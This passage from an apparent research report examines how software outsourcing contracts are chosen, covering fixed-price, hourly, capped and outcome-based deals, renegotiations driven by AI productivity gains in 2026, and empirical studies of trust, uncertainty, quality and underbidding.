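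This was close to waterfall, and the vendor had a reason to work this way because it was far from the client. A team in Bangalore could not walk over to the client's office with a question, so it needed answers on paper. Video calls and shared tools later made frequent feedback across continents easier, which removed one obstacle to working in iterations. Easier communication does not determine whether the client pays by the sprint, by the hour or for the finished system.

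### Why clients reopened contracts in 2026

In 2026, AI gave clients a new reason to object to paying for hours. Dhruvaraj (2026) reported in *AI productivity pushes IT clients to reopen IT services contracts mid-cycle* that clients were reopening contracts before renewal because vendors needed fewer people for the same work. Some wanted price cuts of 25 to 30 percent, while others asked for more work at the same price or a share of the savings. The pressure was most visible in software development, testing and application maintenance.

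Dhruvaraj gives the example of three engineers doing work that once took five. The same reduction would cut the earlier 1,000-hour job to 600 hours. That job had a cost of $60 an hour, an hourly rate of $80 and a fixed price of $90,000. The figures below ignore the cost of the AI tools.

| Contract and outcome | Client pays | Vendor's cost | Vendor earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the hour, 1,000 hours | $80,000 | $60,000 | $20,000 |
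| By the hour, 600 hours | $48,000 | $36,000 | $12,000 |
| Fixed price, 1,000 hours | $90,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| Fixed price, 600 hours | $90,000 | $36,000 | $54,000 |
| Fixed price after a 30% cut, 600 hours | $63,000 | $36,000 | $27,000 |

A vendor that bills by the hour loses $8,000 of profit by using the tools well, unless it has other work for the same people. It may be tempted to use the tools slowly, and a client who doesn't know how long the job should take won't notice. Under the original fixed price, the vendor earns $24,000 more. It could cut the client's price by 30 percent and still earn almost as much as it first expected.

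The client would pay least under an hourly contract with a vendor that passed on all the savings, but the client would have to trust the vendor or check its hours. A fixed price of $63,000 saves the client less, but the client can see the saving in the contract. This is a good reason to ask for a fixed price even when the specification is no better than before.

A fixed price agreed before the tools improved also causes trouble, because the client sees the vendor's profit grow and wants to renegotiate for a share of it. "AI moves in months; contracts move in years," said Sridhar Mantha, who runs a generative AI services business. Biswajit Maity, an analyst at Gartner, told Dhruvaraj that these renegotiations were becoming more common but not yet widespread. Most involved large companies that were experienced in buying IT services and could measure what AI had saved.

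Maity also included ticket-based pricing, where the client pays for each support request, among the models under most pressure. AI agents can now reset passwords and sort requests with little or no human help. A client that pays $15 a ticket, a price that once reflected 10 minutes of someone's time, has much the same complaint as one that pays by the hour. Reuters' *AI Reshapes India's IT Services Sector Contracts* (2026) reports that clients are demanding steep price cuts, and that industry executives say they are losing some work because customers use AI to do it themselves.

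### Outcome-based deals are still small

Outcome-based pricing ties payment to a measured result for the client. In principle this avoids arguments about hours, because the client pays for the result however little work it took. News reports and executives use the term more loosely. Das, in *As AI changes pricing, IT firms see uptick in outcome-based deals*, includes deals in which clients pay for actual usage, and the head of the vendor HCLTech spoke to reporters of "output and outcome-based pricing" together. Payment for each completed feature is payment for output, not outcome, because the client could owe the full sum for ten working features that nobody uses.

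Even with this loose definition, the shares are small. Das described a small uptick in August 2026 and gave the following figures:

- Coforge, a mid-sized Indian vendor, earned about 6 to 7 percent of its revenue from outcome-based contracts, judging by its current pace.
- Cognizant was signing 45 percent of its business process contracts on outcome-based terms.
- Infosys gave no percentage. Its chief executive, Salil Parekh, said clients were more interested, but that such deals had not become a large part of the company's activity.

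HCLTech's chief executive was similarly cautious in April. Mint reported that he described a trend towards output and outcomes, which his company strongly supported, but had no revenue impact to announce.

The Cognizant figure is the most impressive and the easiest to misread, because it covers business process work rather than software development and describes only contracts the company is now signing, which may be a small share of all its contracts. Business process work also suits this kind of payment unusually well. If a vendor handles insurance claims, for example, both sides can count how many it settles correctly within five days and use years of records to set a price. Infosys was already offering some clients per-transaction prices in fiscal 2015, well before the current AI tools.

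New software rarely comes with such a record. A clinic might want its booking system to reduce missed appointments, but the result also depends on whether receptionists use the reminders and patients read them. If patients still miss appointments, the vendor and the clinic will disagree about whether the software is at fault. Infosys warns investors in its 2025 report that it may be unable to bill for work when it misses a performance goal, especially if the contract didn't clearly state what it depended on the client to do. An outcome-based contract can therefore be incomplete even though it doesn't have to list features.

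Das reports a healthcare deal at Tech Mahindra that uses both kinds of measure. The price depends on cutting support tickets by about 40 percent, the average time to resolve a problem by 20 percent, and technical debt (shortcuts in existing code that make later changes harder) by 30 to 35 percent. The support system can count tickets and time their resolution, although the count will also drop if frustrated users stop reporting problems. Technical debt has no natural unit, so the parties have to agree on a specification for measuring it before they can tell whether it has fallen by 30 percent.

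Many new deals mix several kinds of payment. Saurabh Gupta, president of HfS Research, described deals that combine a subscription for the software platform, a charge for consumption and a payment for performance. The consumption charge can cover weeks of human work or tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies meter the use of their models. A charge per token works much like an hourly rate, because the client pays for the extra steps if an AI agent takes more than expected. Part of a deal sold as "outcome-based" can therefore carry the same risk as time and materials.

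### Better specifications or less labour?

A rise in fixed-price work could mean that clients and vendors have become better at describing software in advance. It could also mean that the work takes less labour, which changes the value of a fixed price even if specifications are just as vague. Bajari and Tadelis's model helps to separate these explanations. In the earlier example, a fixed price saved $10,000 and haggling cost $30,000, so a fixed price was worthwhile only if the chance of a gap was below one in three.

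Suppose AI tools raise the saving to $20,000, because a vendor with a fixed price uses them fully and a vendor paid by the hour does not. The client should now accept a fixed price as long as the chance of a gap is below two in three, even though the specification is no better than before. The client gains more from giving the vendor a reason to work efficiently, so it can tolerate more arguments.

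Before the current AI tools, improvements in specification probably played some part. Natarajan said in 2015 that fixed prices made sense when a vendor could apply ready-made templates in the industries it specialised in. A vendor that has built claims systems for five insurers knows most of what the sixth will leave out of its specification and roughly how many hours the omissions will take, so it can set a safe price even when the specification is incomplete. Alok Shende, another analyst in the same article, pointed to other causes, namely reusable code, which reduces labour, and better project management, which helps a vendor keep to its estimate.

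Explanations of the trend in 2026 focus almost entirely on labour. Keith Bachman, an analyst at BMO Capital Markets, wrote in April that it was becoming "increasingly difficult to sustain hours-based economics" as productivity rose. The executives and analysts in the reports by Mint, Das and Dhruvaraj give similar reasons, and none of them credits clients with writing better requirements. Some of them sell AI services and have an interest in exaggerating the change, but the risk warnings in Infosys' annual reports are consistent with their explanation. In 2015, the company warned that it might misjudge the resources and time needed, wages and exchange rates when setting a fixed price. By 2025 it had added "the extent of automation and productivity gains we may be able to achieve", because a vendor now also has to estimate how much the tools will improve during the contract.

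The size of the job may also matter. According to Das, outcome-based prices work well for AI projects because such projects tend to be small and short, with results the client can measure. Dividing work into small pieces may make each piece easier to specify, even though the client is no better at describing the whole system.

AI cannot explain most of the growth in fixed-price contracting since 2009, because most of it came before AI tools could write much code. Its effect on the latest figures is uneven. The fixed-price share rose at EPAM and Cognizant but stayed at 54 percent at Infosys, where it may still rise. The value of Infosys's contracted but undelivered work grew by 24 percent in fiscal 2026, while its revenue grew by about 10 percent. That total mostly leaves out hourly contracts, so its growth may be an early sign of a higher fixed-price share, but it would also grow if clients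 signed the same kinds of contract for more years.

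## What decides which contract the parties choose?

To learn why some clients agreed to pay by the hour while others insisted on a fixed price, researchers have compared the projects done under each type of contract, using individual contracts mostly from the 1990s and early 2000s. Bajari and Tadelis's model predicts that clients will pay by the hour when the specification is likely to have gaps, and the contracts broadly support that prediction. They also suggest that the choice depends on whether the client knows and trusts the vendor, which the simple version of the model leaves out.

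### Uncertain requirements, large teams and scarce staff

In *Contracts in Offshore Software Development*, Gopal, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues (2003) studied 93 offshore projects by a leading Indian vendor. Some had a fixed price, and clients paid for the others by the hour. Requirement uncertainty, the size of the project team and a shortage of staff all had a statistically significant effect on which contract the parties signed.

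Only requirement uncertainty concerns the specification. Team size probably matters because it multiplies the cost of a wrong estimate. If a project runs two weeks late, a team of five costs the vendor an extra $24,000 at the earlier figure of $60 an hour, and a team of 40 costs it $192,000. A shortage of programmers can make a project late even when the specification is perfect, so a vendor that expects a shortage has a reason to avoid fixed prices. If clients are competing for its staff, it can also turn away those who insist on a fixed price. The choice of contract may therefore depend on the labour market as well as on how well anyone can describe the software.

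The study covers 1995 to 1998, according to the catalogue entry for a 2009 reprint. All the projects belonged to one vendor, so the results may partly reflect that company's policies. The sample also leaves out projects the vendor never won. If a client and a vendor gave up because they couldn't agree on how to pay for a vague project, that would be good evidence that uncertainty matters, but there would be no contract to study.

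A smaller study by Rathinam (2004), *Determinants of Inter-Firm Contractual Relations*, covers 48 contracts of firms in Technopark, a technology park in Thiruvananthapuram, India. Highly uncertain and complex projects tended to have hourly contracts, while a fixed price was adequate for simple, well-defined work such as web design. The jobs were small, most commonly about 400 hours. In more than half of them, the parties later revised the hours or the cost, but the average revision was only about 5 percent and nobody reported a dispute. On a 400-hour job, 5 percent is 20 hours, which is hardly worth a dispute and far less than what Atos and De Beers were arguing about.

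This is weak evidence about custom software, because about 30 percent of the contracts were for business and medical transcription. The uncertainty ratings are also hard to interpret. Rathinam describes a scale from 1 (low) to 3 (high) but reports an average of 0.77, so the analysis must have used some other coding. The comparison between uncertain and simple projects may still be sound, but the exact figures are unreliable.

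### Estimating the cost before and measuring the quality after

"Uncertainty" can refer to two different problems, and a job can have either one without the other. Kalnins and Mayer (2004) separated them in *Relationships and Hybrid Contracts*, a study of 394 IT services contracts. They found that the parties preferred hourly payment when the cost was hard to estimate before the work began, and also when the quality was costly to measure after it ended.

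A hospital might want to move ten years of patient records into a new system. Nobody knows how many records are damaged until the team opens them, so the job might take 200 hours or 600. But the hospital can easily check the result by counting the records in both systems and comparing a sample line by line. A vendor that has to quote a fixed price needs at least $36,000 to avoid a loss in the worst case. If the vendor instead charges $80 an hour, the hospital pays $16,000 if the job takes 200 hours and $48,000 if it takes 600. If the two are equally likely, the hospital pays $32,000 on average, at least $4,000 less than the fixed price, but it has to accept the risk of the larger bill.

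A security review has the opposite problem. An experienced reviewer may know that a program of a certain size takes 200 hours to examine, but the client receives a list of weaknesses and can't tell whether a short list means a safe program or a hasty reviewer. If the reviewer stops after 120 hours, she saves $4,800 under a fixed price of $18,000 but loses $1,600 of profit if she charges by the hour. Hourly payment removes the reward for stopping early, although it doesn't guarantee that she spends the extra 80 hours well.

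| | Quality is cheap to check | Quality is costly to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost is easy to estimate** | A sales report based on existing data | A security review |
| **Cost is hard to estimate** | Moving damaged records | Replacing a bank's main accounting system |

A fixed price works best for the sales report. A client who wants one for the other jobs needs a different remedy for each. More analysis before signing would help the hospital estimate its bill. For example, the vendor could open 500 records and count the damaged ones. More analysis would do little for the security review, because the client already knows how long the review should take. That client needs an acceptance test, such as planting ten known weaknesses in the program and requiring the reviewer to find at least nine.

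Vague requirements tend to cause both problems at once. If the clinic from the earlier example hasn't decided how its booking screen should search for appointments, the vendor can't estimate the hours and the clinic can't say whether the finished screen is right. This may be why people often talk about uncertainty as one thing. The distinction matters most when the client has made progress on only one problem. A client may have excellent tests and still be unable to predict the cost, or have a reliable estimate and still be unable to recognise bad work.

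### Where a capped contract fits

Some of the contracts Kalnins and Mayer studied were hourly with a cap. In the earlier example, the vendor expected the job to take 1,000 hours, at a cost to itself of $60 an hour, and charged $80 an hour. A cap of $100,000 would cover 1,250 hours at that rate. The table compares this capped contract with the fixed price of $90,000.

| Hours the job takes | Client pays with the cap | Vendor earns with the cap | Client pays at a fixed price | Vendor earns at a fixed price |
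|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $80,000 | $20,000 | $90,000 | $30,000 |
| 1,250 | $100,000 | $25,000 | $90,000 | $15,000 |
| 1,500 | $100,000 | $10,000 | $90,000 | $0 |
| 1,800 | $100,000 | −$8,000 | $90,000 | −$18,000 |

Below the cap, the vendor earns $20 for each extra hour, as under an ordinary hourly contract. Above the cap, each extra hour costs the vendor $60, as under a fixed price. The vendor's profit is therefore highest at exactly 1,250 hours. The cap protects the client from a very large bill but gives the vendor little reason to finish in 1,000 hours.

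In return, the client can change its mind without renegotiating as long as the bill stays below the cap. The vendor is also less tempted to skimp than under a fixed price, at least until the money starts to run out. In *Ex post adaptations and hybrid contracts in software development services*, Fink, Lichtenstein and Wyss (2013) summarise the argument that, for these reasons, capped contracts suit jobs with moderately uncertain costs. They also suit jobs whose quality is moderately expensive to check.

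A cap is only useful if the client has a rough idea of the cost. At $82,000, the cap in the example would leave the vendor with almost all the risk of a fixed price and none of the reward for finishing early, so few vendors would accept it. At $200,000, it would hardly differ from an ordinary hourly contract. To choose something in between, the client has to know the main features of the software and roughly what they should cost, even if it decides the details later.

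Kalnins and Mayer also expected clients to want caps when they hadn't yet built up a relationship with the vendor. Fink and colleagues note that the 394 contracts did not confirm this. Other researchers had already found signs that a vendor's record matters.

### How reputation affects the contract

A client that pays by the hour has to trust the vendor not to waste time. *Reputation Effects and the Limits of Contracting* (Banerjee and Duflo, 2000) examines how vendors earn that trust, using data on 230 projects by 125 Indian firms that wrote custom software. Ben Olken (2008) sets out their model in the MIT lecture *Firms and Contracts Lecture 1*. In the model, nobody knows how difficult a project is until work starts. Some vendors are reliable, while others are prone to overruns. When a project runs over, the vendor can blame the client for changing the requirements, and the client can blame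 the vendor for working badly. A court can't tell who is right, so the parties can't rely on a clause that makes whoever caused the overrun pay for it.

The client can protect itself by refusing to hire a bad vendor again, or by setting a fixed price so that the vendor pays for overruns. But a fixed price also makes the vendor pay for overruns that aren't its fault. It may also tempt the client to misbehave, for example by claiming that an expensive new feature was always in the specification. Vendors in the model therefore want to work by the hour, but clients agree only if the vendor has a good reputation.

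This leads to three predictions about who gets hourly contracts:

- Vendors should work by the hour more often for clients they have worked for before, because those clients have seen how they behave.
- Projects for a vendor's own parent company should also be hourly more often.
- Young firms should have more fixed-price contracts than older ones. Firms that never win repeat business eventually close, so a firm that has survived for years is more likely to be reliable.

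Banerjee and Duflo tested the model with an ordered probit, a statistical method for outcomes that have a natural order. They coded a fixed-price contract as 1, a mixed contract as 2 and a time-and-materials contract as 3. The method assumes that each project has a hidden score for how strongly it leans towards hourly payment. For contract c of firm i, the score is

αR + βX + γZ + δM + v + ω

where R measures the firm's reputation, X describes the project and M describes the client. The researchers also controlled for other characteristics of the firm. The last two terms are a firm effect, shared by all of a firm's contracts, and chance. If the score is below a first threshold, the parties sign a fixed-price contract. Between the first threshold and a second, higher one they sign a mixed contract, and above the second they agree on hourly payment. The method estimates the thresholds along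 with the effect of each characteristic.

A made-up example shows how to read the result. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 0.5, and a young firm has an average score of 0. It would get a fixed price 50 percent of the time, a mixed contract 19 percent and an hourly contract 31 percent. If an established firm's average score were 0.5 higher, those chances would be 31, 19 and 50 percent. A coefficient of 0.5 therefore raises the chance of an hourly contract by 19 percentage points in this case, not 50.

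The results supported the general idea. Firms' contracts varied with characteristics that plausibly reflect their reputation, even after Banerjee and Duflo controlled for other differences between projects, clients and firms. The division of costs after renegotiation also varied with those characteristics. Whichever contract they signed, the parties often bargain again once they know how expensive the project has become, and a client may be more generous to a vendor it trusts. The contracts themselves could also explain some of the difference in who paid, since reputation affected those too.

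Vendors with a good reputation may get hourly contracts for reasons other than trust. They have more clients to choose from, so they can insist on the terms they like. *On Vendor Preferences for Contract Types in Offshore Software Projects* cites earlier research that found offshore vendors earned higher profits on average from hourly contracts, which would give them a reason to insist. A parent company also has less to fear from paying a subsidiary by the hour, because an overrun costs the group as a whole the same amount under either contract.

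Banerjee and Duflo collected all their information from the vendors' chief executives, other senior staff and project managers. A manager explaining an old overrun has an incentive to blame the client. The data are also from the 1990s, as the researchers finished a first draft in November 1998. Foreign clients then had fewer ways to monitor a team in Bangalore than they do now, so they had more reason to rely on a firm's age or past projects.

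### Why expected future work keeps a vendor honest

A good record shows how a vendor behaved in the past, but the client also needs a reason to expect the same in future. Olken explains one such reason using a 1996 model by the economist Jean Tirole. A vendor receives a price p for each job, and doing the job well costs it G. After each job, there is a probability λ that the relationship ends for unrelated reasons. A vendor that always works well expects to earn (p − G)/λ in total. If it does a bad job at no cost, it keeps the whole of p once, and the client never pays it again. Honest work is therefore better for the vendor when

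(p − G)/λ ≥ p, or λ ≤ 1 − G/p.

Suppose each project brings in $80,000 and costs $60,000 to do well. The vendor will work honestly if the chance of the relationship ending after each project is at most one in four, which means an average of at least four projects with this client, including the current one. This calculation overstates the temptation to cheat, because even bad software costs something to write. If a careless version cost $40,000, the profit from cheating would be only $40,000, and two expected projects would be enough.

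This explains why a large company might reasonably pay a regular vendor by the hour even though it can't check every timesheet. The same company should be more careful with a vendor it plans to use once. A clinic that buys one booking system every ten years has little future work to offer, so it should want a fixed price or a cap, even for the same software.

It also makes starting out hard for new vendors. Olken points out that sellers may have to take a loss at first to establish a relationship, and that their contracts will change once they have. Accepting a fixed price for a risky project is one way to take that loss. If the vendor absorbs an overrun on its first project without complaint, the client may trust it enough to pay by the hour for the next.

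### Five kinds of contract at one bank

Fink and colleagues could study uncertainty and trust together because they had 270 development contracts signed by a single client, a leading international bank based in Europe, between January 2000 and April 2003. The bank bought software from about 100 vendors and employed some 3,000 people in its own IT department, so it knew a great deal about the work it was paying for.

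About a third of the contracts were neither ordinary fixed price nor ordinary time and materials. Fourteen of these, the smallest group, were capped. Another 42 had a fixed price and no procedure for changing the specification. The researchers call these "firm" fixed-price contracts, a stricter use of the term than in US federal purchasing, because at the bank the specification couldn't change either.

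A client leaves out the change procedure to deny the vendor extra income from changes, such as the $100 an hour in the earlier example. But the client then can't correct its own mistakes, so it has to be very sure of what it wants. Managers at the bank said they seldom used this kind of contract because it required the most complete designs. They used one for an electronic archive.

Another 32 contracts were mixed, with a fixed price for some of the work and an hourly rate for the rest. According to Fink and colleagues, Banerjee and Duflo describe a common version in which the vendor writes the specification and technical design by the hour, then programs and tests the software for a fixed price. The client pays for the analysis however long it takes, and nobody has to price the programming until the analysis is finished. The work still follows a waterfall sequence, and the arrangement doesn't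 help with anything the client discovers only after using the software.

| Type of contract | Number | Average price | Average length | Vendor's earlier work for the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price, no changes | 42 | $170,000 | 129 days | $0.4 million |
| Fixed price with a change procedure | 139 | $284,000 | 183 days | $4.6 million |
| Mixed | 32 | $632,000 | 230 days | $5.8 million |
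| Capped time and materials | 14 | $321,000 | 242 days | $3.7 million |
| Time and materials | 43 | $324,000 | 222 days | $7.1 million |

The last column gives the average value of the contracts the vendor had already signed with the bank since January 2000. Among the fixed-price contracts, vendors that had to accept a ban on changes had done less than a tenth as much work for the bank as the others. Among the hourly contracts, vendors with a price cap had done about half as much as those without one. Kalnins and Mayer had expected this pattern for price caps, and Fink and colleagues found a similar one for the ban on changes.

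The breakdown of the bank's contracts also differs by number and by value. The two fixed-price types make up 67 percent of the contracts but 55 percent of their total value. Mixed contracts make up 12 percent of the number and 24 percent of the value, because the bank used them for some of its largest projects.

### Testing uncertainty and trust together

To compare the influences on the bank's choice, Fink and colleagues ranked the five types by completeness, meaning how much the parties settle before signing, from 1 for ordinary time and materials to 5 for a fixed price without changes. A complete contract leaves an untrustworthy vendor less room to take advantage of the client, but it costs more to write, especially if the project is uncertain. *Contract Design Choices and the Balance of Ex-Ante and Ex-Post Transaction Costs* similarly describes the decision as a balance between costs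 before and after signing. Before signing, writing the proposal, the specification and the contract took more than 10 percent of the total hours in most of Rathinam's cases.

The bank had not recorded how uncertain each project was, so the researchers inferred it from the contracts. They assumed that longer and more expensive projects were more uncertain, and that projects with many intermediate deliverables (partial results that trigger a payment) in the contract were less uncertain. They also assumed that local vendors, and vendors that had done more work for the bank, posed less risk to it.

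All five measures were related to completeness in the expected direction. The coefficients below come from the most detailed of the simpler regressions, which also controlled for the vendor's size and age and the length of the documents. Each coefficient is the change in completeness, in standard deviations, when a measure rises by one standard deviation. The researchers used logarithms for price, duration and earlier work.

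| Measure | Effect on completeness |
|---|---|
| Price | −0.26 |
| Duration | −0.11 |
| Intermediate deliverables | +0.31 |
| Earlier work for the bank | −0.16 |
| Local vendor | −0.18 |
| Size of the vendor | −0.28 |

The effect of duration was only weakly significant. Together with the vendor's age and the two measures of the documents, neither of which had a clear effect at the usual 5 percent level, these measures explain about 35 percent of the variation in completeness. Other factors therefore determined most of the bank's choice. The bank's project managers might have been able to identify them, but the researchers had no access to the managers.

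Intermediate deliverables had the largest effect, but they are a doubtful measure of uncertainty. A client with a fixed-price contract usually needs such milestones to decide when to pay, while a client that pays by the hour can pay the monthly bill. The number of deliverables may therefore result from the contract type rather than reflect how uncertain the project was.

Price has a similar weakness, because a fixed price normally includes a premium for risk. Fink and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only the part of the price they could predict from how closely the new system had to connect with the bank's other systems. The effect of price remained. But one of the researchers had rated those connections by reading the contracts, and systems with many connections may get less complete contracts for reasons unrelated to price.

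A large project may also need a different contract because of its size alone. In *Why Project Size Matters for Contract Choice in Software Development Outsourcing*, Fink and Lichtenstein point out that the contract affects how the client and vendor coordinate their work, as well as their incentives and how they share risk. Even if everyone knew what the software should do, the bank might have paid by the hour for part of a big project because its own staff had to work with the vendor's every day.

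The measure of trust is also incomplete, because it counts only contracts since January 2000. A vendor that had worked for the bank throughout the 1990s would be counted as new at the start of the period. About two thirds of the vendors that accepted a ban on changes were international, compared with about one in seven of those with ordinary fixed-price contracts. The bank may have distrusted foreign vendors, or it may have sent them simple, self-contained jobs because those were easier to manage from a distance.

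### What uncertain scope explains and what trust explains

The studies agree that clients are more likely to pay by the hour when a project is hard to predict. Kalnins and Mayer found this across 394 contracts, and the much weaker evidence from Technopark and the bank also supports it. The agreement makes the finding somewhat more credible because the researchers studied different clients and vendors and measured uncertainty differently. But price, duration and managers' ratings are all indirect measures of how incomplete a specification is. A more direct test would be to count the changes clients requested after signing and check whether the projects with the most changes had hourly contracts.

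Uncertainty is also hard to separate from trust, because clients don't assign projects to vendors at random. Rathinam found that firms with a good reputation tended to get the most complicated and uncertain projects. Imagine a client that always pays trusted vendors by the hour and new vendors a fixed price. It sends 80 percent of its uncertain projects to trusted vendors, but only 40 percent of its clear ones. A researcher would find that 80 percent of the uncertain projects were hourly, compared with 40 percent of the clear ones, even though the client never considers uncertainty when it chooses a contract. Banerjee and Duflo, and Fink and colleagues, reduced this problem by accounting for both uncertainty and trust, but only as well as they could measure them.

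Trust seems to better explain how tightly the bank's contracts limited vendors than whether they paid a fixed price or an hourly rate. Vendors with capped hourly contracts had done less earlier work for the bank than vendors with ordinary fixed-price contracts, so the bank was not simply moving vendors from fixed to hourly payment as it got to know them. When Fink and colleagues grouped the contracts into two or three broad types, the effects of earlier work and location weakened and were often not significant. An unfamiliar vendor could get an hourly contract if the job called for one, but the contract was more likely to have a cap.

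Trust can't explain the long-term trend at the large Indian vendors either. In Banerjee and Duflo's model, firms should get more hourly contracts as they build a reputation, yet the fixed-price share at Infosys grew as the company became better known. This doesn't refute the model, which compares firms that sell custom software at the same time, but it suggests that other influences have outweighed any tendency for reputable firms to get hourly contracts.

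## Which contract gives better software, and who profits from it?

Clients tend to pay by the hour when a project is hard to predict, so hourly projects may fail more often even if the contract makes no difference. Suppose 10 percent of predictable projects and 40 percent of unpredictable ones fail under either contract. If 80 of 100 hourly projects are unpredictable, but only 20 of 100 fixed-price ones are, then 34 of the hourly projects and 16 of the fixed-price ones will fail. Someone who compared the two totals would conclude that hourly payment more than doubles the risk of failure, although in this example it has no effect.

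Researchers call this a selection problem. It can also make hourly contracts look better than they are, if clients pay their most trusted vendors by the hour and those vendors do better work.

### What the vendor earns

A simple comparison of contracts can be misleading, as the 105 projects that Gopal and Koka studied show. A Bangalore software company with about 5,000 employees completed all of them within two years.

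| Average per project | Fixed price (61 projects) | Hourly (44 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's profit (currency not stated) | 247,000 | 102,000 |
| Size of the team | 10.8 | 7.5 |
| Earlier projects for the same client | 10.5 | 4.4 |
| Uncertainty of the requirements, from 1 to 5 | 2.30 | 2.15 |
| Quality of the software, from 1 to 5 | 3.95 | 3.64 |

Gopal and Koka found that the vendor earned about 54,000 less from a fixed-price project than from a comparable hourly one, after allowing for size, length, staff turnover and several other differences. Before these adjustments, the average fixed-price project earned 2.4 times as much as the average hourly one, but fixed-price projects took about 50% more work, and bigger projects earned more. Profits varied more than three times as much under a fixed price, as we would expect when the vendor pays for its own overruns.

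The hourly projects in this sample were not noticeably less certain than the others, so uncertainty cannot explain much of the difference. Repeat clients also tended to have fixed-price contracts, the opposite of what Banerjee and Duflo's model of reputation predicts.

Adjusting for differences in the data does not help with differences that nobody recorded. A manager might insist on hourly payment because the client's staff gave vague answers at the first meeting. In *On Vendor Preferences for Contract Types in Offshore Software Projects*, Gopal and Sivaramakrishnan tried to deal with this using a method called switching regression on 93 projects by an Indian vendor. In outline, the method works like this:

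1. Estimate how likely each project was to get a fixed price, given what the data show about it.
2. Estimate what determines profit separately for the fixed-price and the hourly projects. If a project looked almost certain to get a fixed price but the client paid by the hour, some unrecorded reason probably tipped the choice. An extra term in each equation corrects for such reasons.
3. Use both equations to predict what a project would earn under each contract.

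Suppose the second step shows that a fixed-price project earns the vendor $3,000 per team member, minus $20,000, while an hourly project earns $1,000 per member, plus $10,000. With a team of five, the vendor would lose $5,000 under a fixed price and earn $15,000 by the hour. With a team of 25, it would earn $55,000 under a fixed price and $35,000 by the hour. The vendor should therefore prefer a fixed price for any team larger than 15.

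The real equations also differed between the two contracts. The vendor would do better with a fixed price on larger and longer projects with larger teams, and better with hourly payment when programmers were likely to leave. The second result makes sense because a replacement has to learn the system, and under a fixed price the vendor pays for that time.

The first result is more surprising, since a wrong estimate costs more on a large project. The researchers attribute it to the vendor knowing its own abilities better than the client does. Suppose a client believes that a job will take 10,000 hours and agrees to a fixed price of $800,000, but the vendor knows that it needs only 8,000. If each hour costs the vendor $60, it makes a profit of $320,000. If the client paid $80 an hour instead, the profit would be $160,000. On a job a tenth of the size, the fixed price would bring in only $16,000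 more than hourly payment.

A vendor may therefore earn more from hourly contracts on average but still have good reason to ask for a fixed price on its largest projects. This conclusion relies on predicted profits under contracts the parties did not sign, so it is only as reliable as the model of how they chose between contract types.

### Why the fixed-price software was better

Fixed-price projects at the Bangalore vendor scored 0.27 points higher on quality than comparable hourly ones, which is about half of the typical variation between projects. We might have expected the opposite, since a vendor with a fixed price can save money by skimping on quality. *The role of contracts on quality and returns to quality* (2010) also found higher quality under fixed price, in 100 projects by a leading Indian vendor. It attributes the difference to vendors putting their better-trained staff on fixed-price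 projects, where the vendors have the most to lose.

A vendor loses money when it redoes faulty work under a fixed-price contract, but may profit from it under an hourly one. If a mistake takes 20 hours to fix, the vendor spends $1,200 on the repair. It loses that money under a fixed price, but under an hourly contract it charges the client $1,600 and earns $400, unless the client refuses to pay. Consistent with this, the 2010 study found that higher quality was associated with higher profit margins only under fixed-price contracts.

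This incentive covers only faults the vendor has to fix at its own expense. If the code works on delivery but is so badly organised that every later change takes twice as long, the vendor may never pay for the extra work. A fixed price could therefore give the client more reliable software and still leave it with high maintenance costs.

The quality scores in Gopal and Koka's study also have a weakness, because they came from the vendor's own business unit managers, who were financially responsible for the projects. The researchers could check the scores against faults and modification requests for 46 projects, and projects with more of either scored lower. But among these projects, managers rated fixed-price ones 0.38 points higher than hourly ones with the same number of faults and requests. The managers may have noticed real advantages that these counts miss, or they may have been biased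 toward fixed-price projects. Ratings from clients would help settle this, although the researchers point out that clients often struggle to judge software quality.

### When the parties are flexible

Gopal and Koka asked the managers how flexible the client and vendor had been in applying the contract's terms on payment, warranties, testing, disputes and project management. Flexibility increased the vendor's profit only under fixed-price contracts and improved quality only under hourly ones.

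The researchers think flexibility helps whichever side carries more of the risk. Under a fixed price, a client might agree to drop a feature that turned out to be very expensive, which saves the vendor from a loss. Under an hourly contract, the vendor might assign better programmers than it promised, or fix faults after the warranty ends.

One extra point of vendor flexibility, on a scale from 1 to 5, added about 119,000 more to profit under fixed price than under hourly payment, but it added 0.26 points more to quality under hourly payment. At average flexibility, fixed-price projects scored 0.27 points higher on quality, so one extra point would almost eliminate their advantage. An hourly client with a flexible vendor may therefore get software about as good as it would under a fixed price.

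The same managers rated both flexibility and quality, so they may have given high marks on both to projects they remembered fondly. But this bias would not easily explain why the two ratings were correlated only under hourly payment. The profit figures are more reliable because they came from the company's accounts.

Whatever the contract, clients with a more experienced IT department received better software, and the vendor earned more from working for them. The vendor also delivered higher quality to clients it had worked for before, but made less money from them.

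### Why the lowest bid is often too low

A fixed price can also affect which vendor the client chooses, which the comparisons so far have taken for granted. The client can compare vendors by a single total and may be tempted to take the lowest.

When several equally good vendors estimate the same job, some will guess too high and some too low. The vendor with the lowest guess will probably offer the lowest price and win, so the winner is likely to have underestimated the work even if the vendors are right on average. This is called the winner's curse, and *Over-Optimism in Software Development Projects* (Jørgensen and Grimstad, 2005) applied it to software.

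Jørgensen, in *A Strong Focus on Low Price When Selecting Software Providers*, gives a formula for the expected overrun:

(1 − ρ × σₐ/σₑ)(1 − w)

Here ρ is the correlation between estimated and actual effort, σₐ and σₑ are the standard deviations of actual and estimated effort, and w is the winner's estimate divided by the average estimate. The formula assumes that vendors are right on average and that effort follows a normal distribution. In Jørgensen's example, the correlation is 0.6, the estimates vary twice as much as the actual effort, and the winner's estimate is half the average. The expected overrun is (1 − 0.6 × 0.5) × (1 − 0.5), or 35 percent.

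That is 35 percent of the average estimate, not of the winner's. If the average is 1,000 hours and the winner has estimated 500, it should expect to need 850, or 70 percent more than it planned. The job should take less than 1,000 hours because a low estimate is partly a sign that the vendor is faster. The winner bids $80 per estimated hour, or $40,000. Each hour of work costs it $60, so it spends $51,000 and loses $11,000.

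If the specification has gaps, the vendor can reduce its loss at the client's expense by delivering the cheapest software that still arguably meets the specification, or by charging for changes.

More bidders make the problem worse, because the lowest of many cost estimates is usually further from the true cost. Jørgensen's *How to Avoid Selecting Providers with Bids Based on Over-Optimistic Cost Estimates* simulates bidding by competent vendors who aim for a 25 percent profit. With only five bidders, the winner made a substantial loss in several realistic scenarios.

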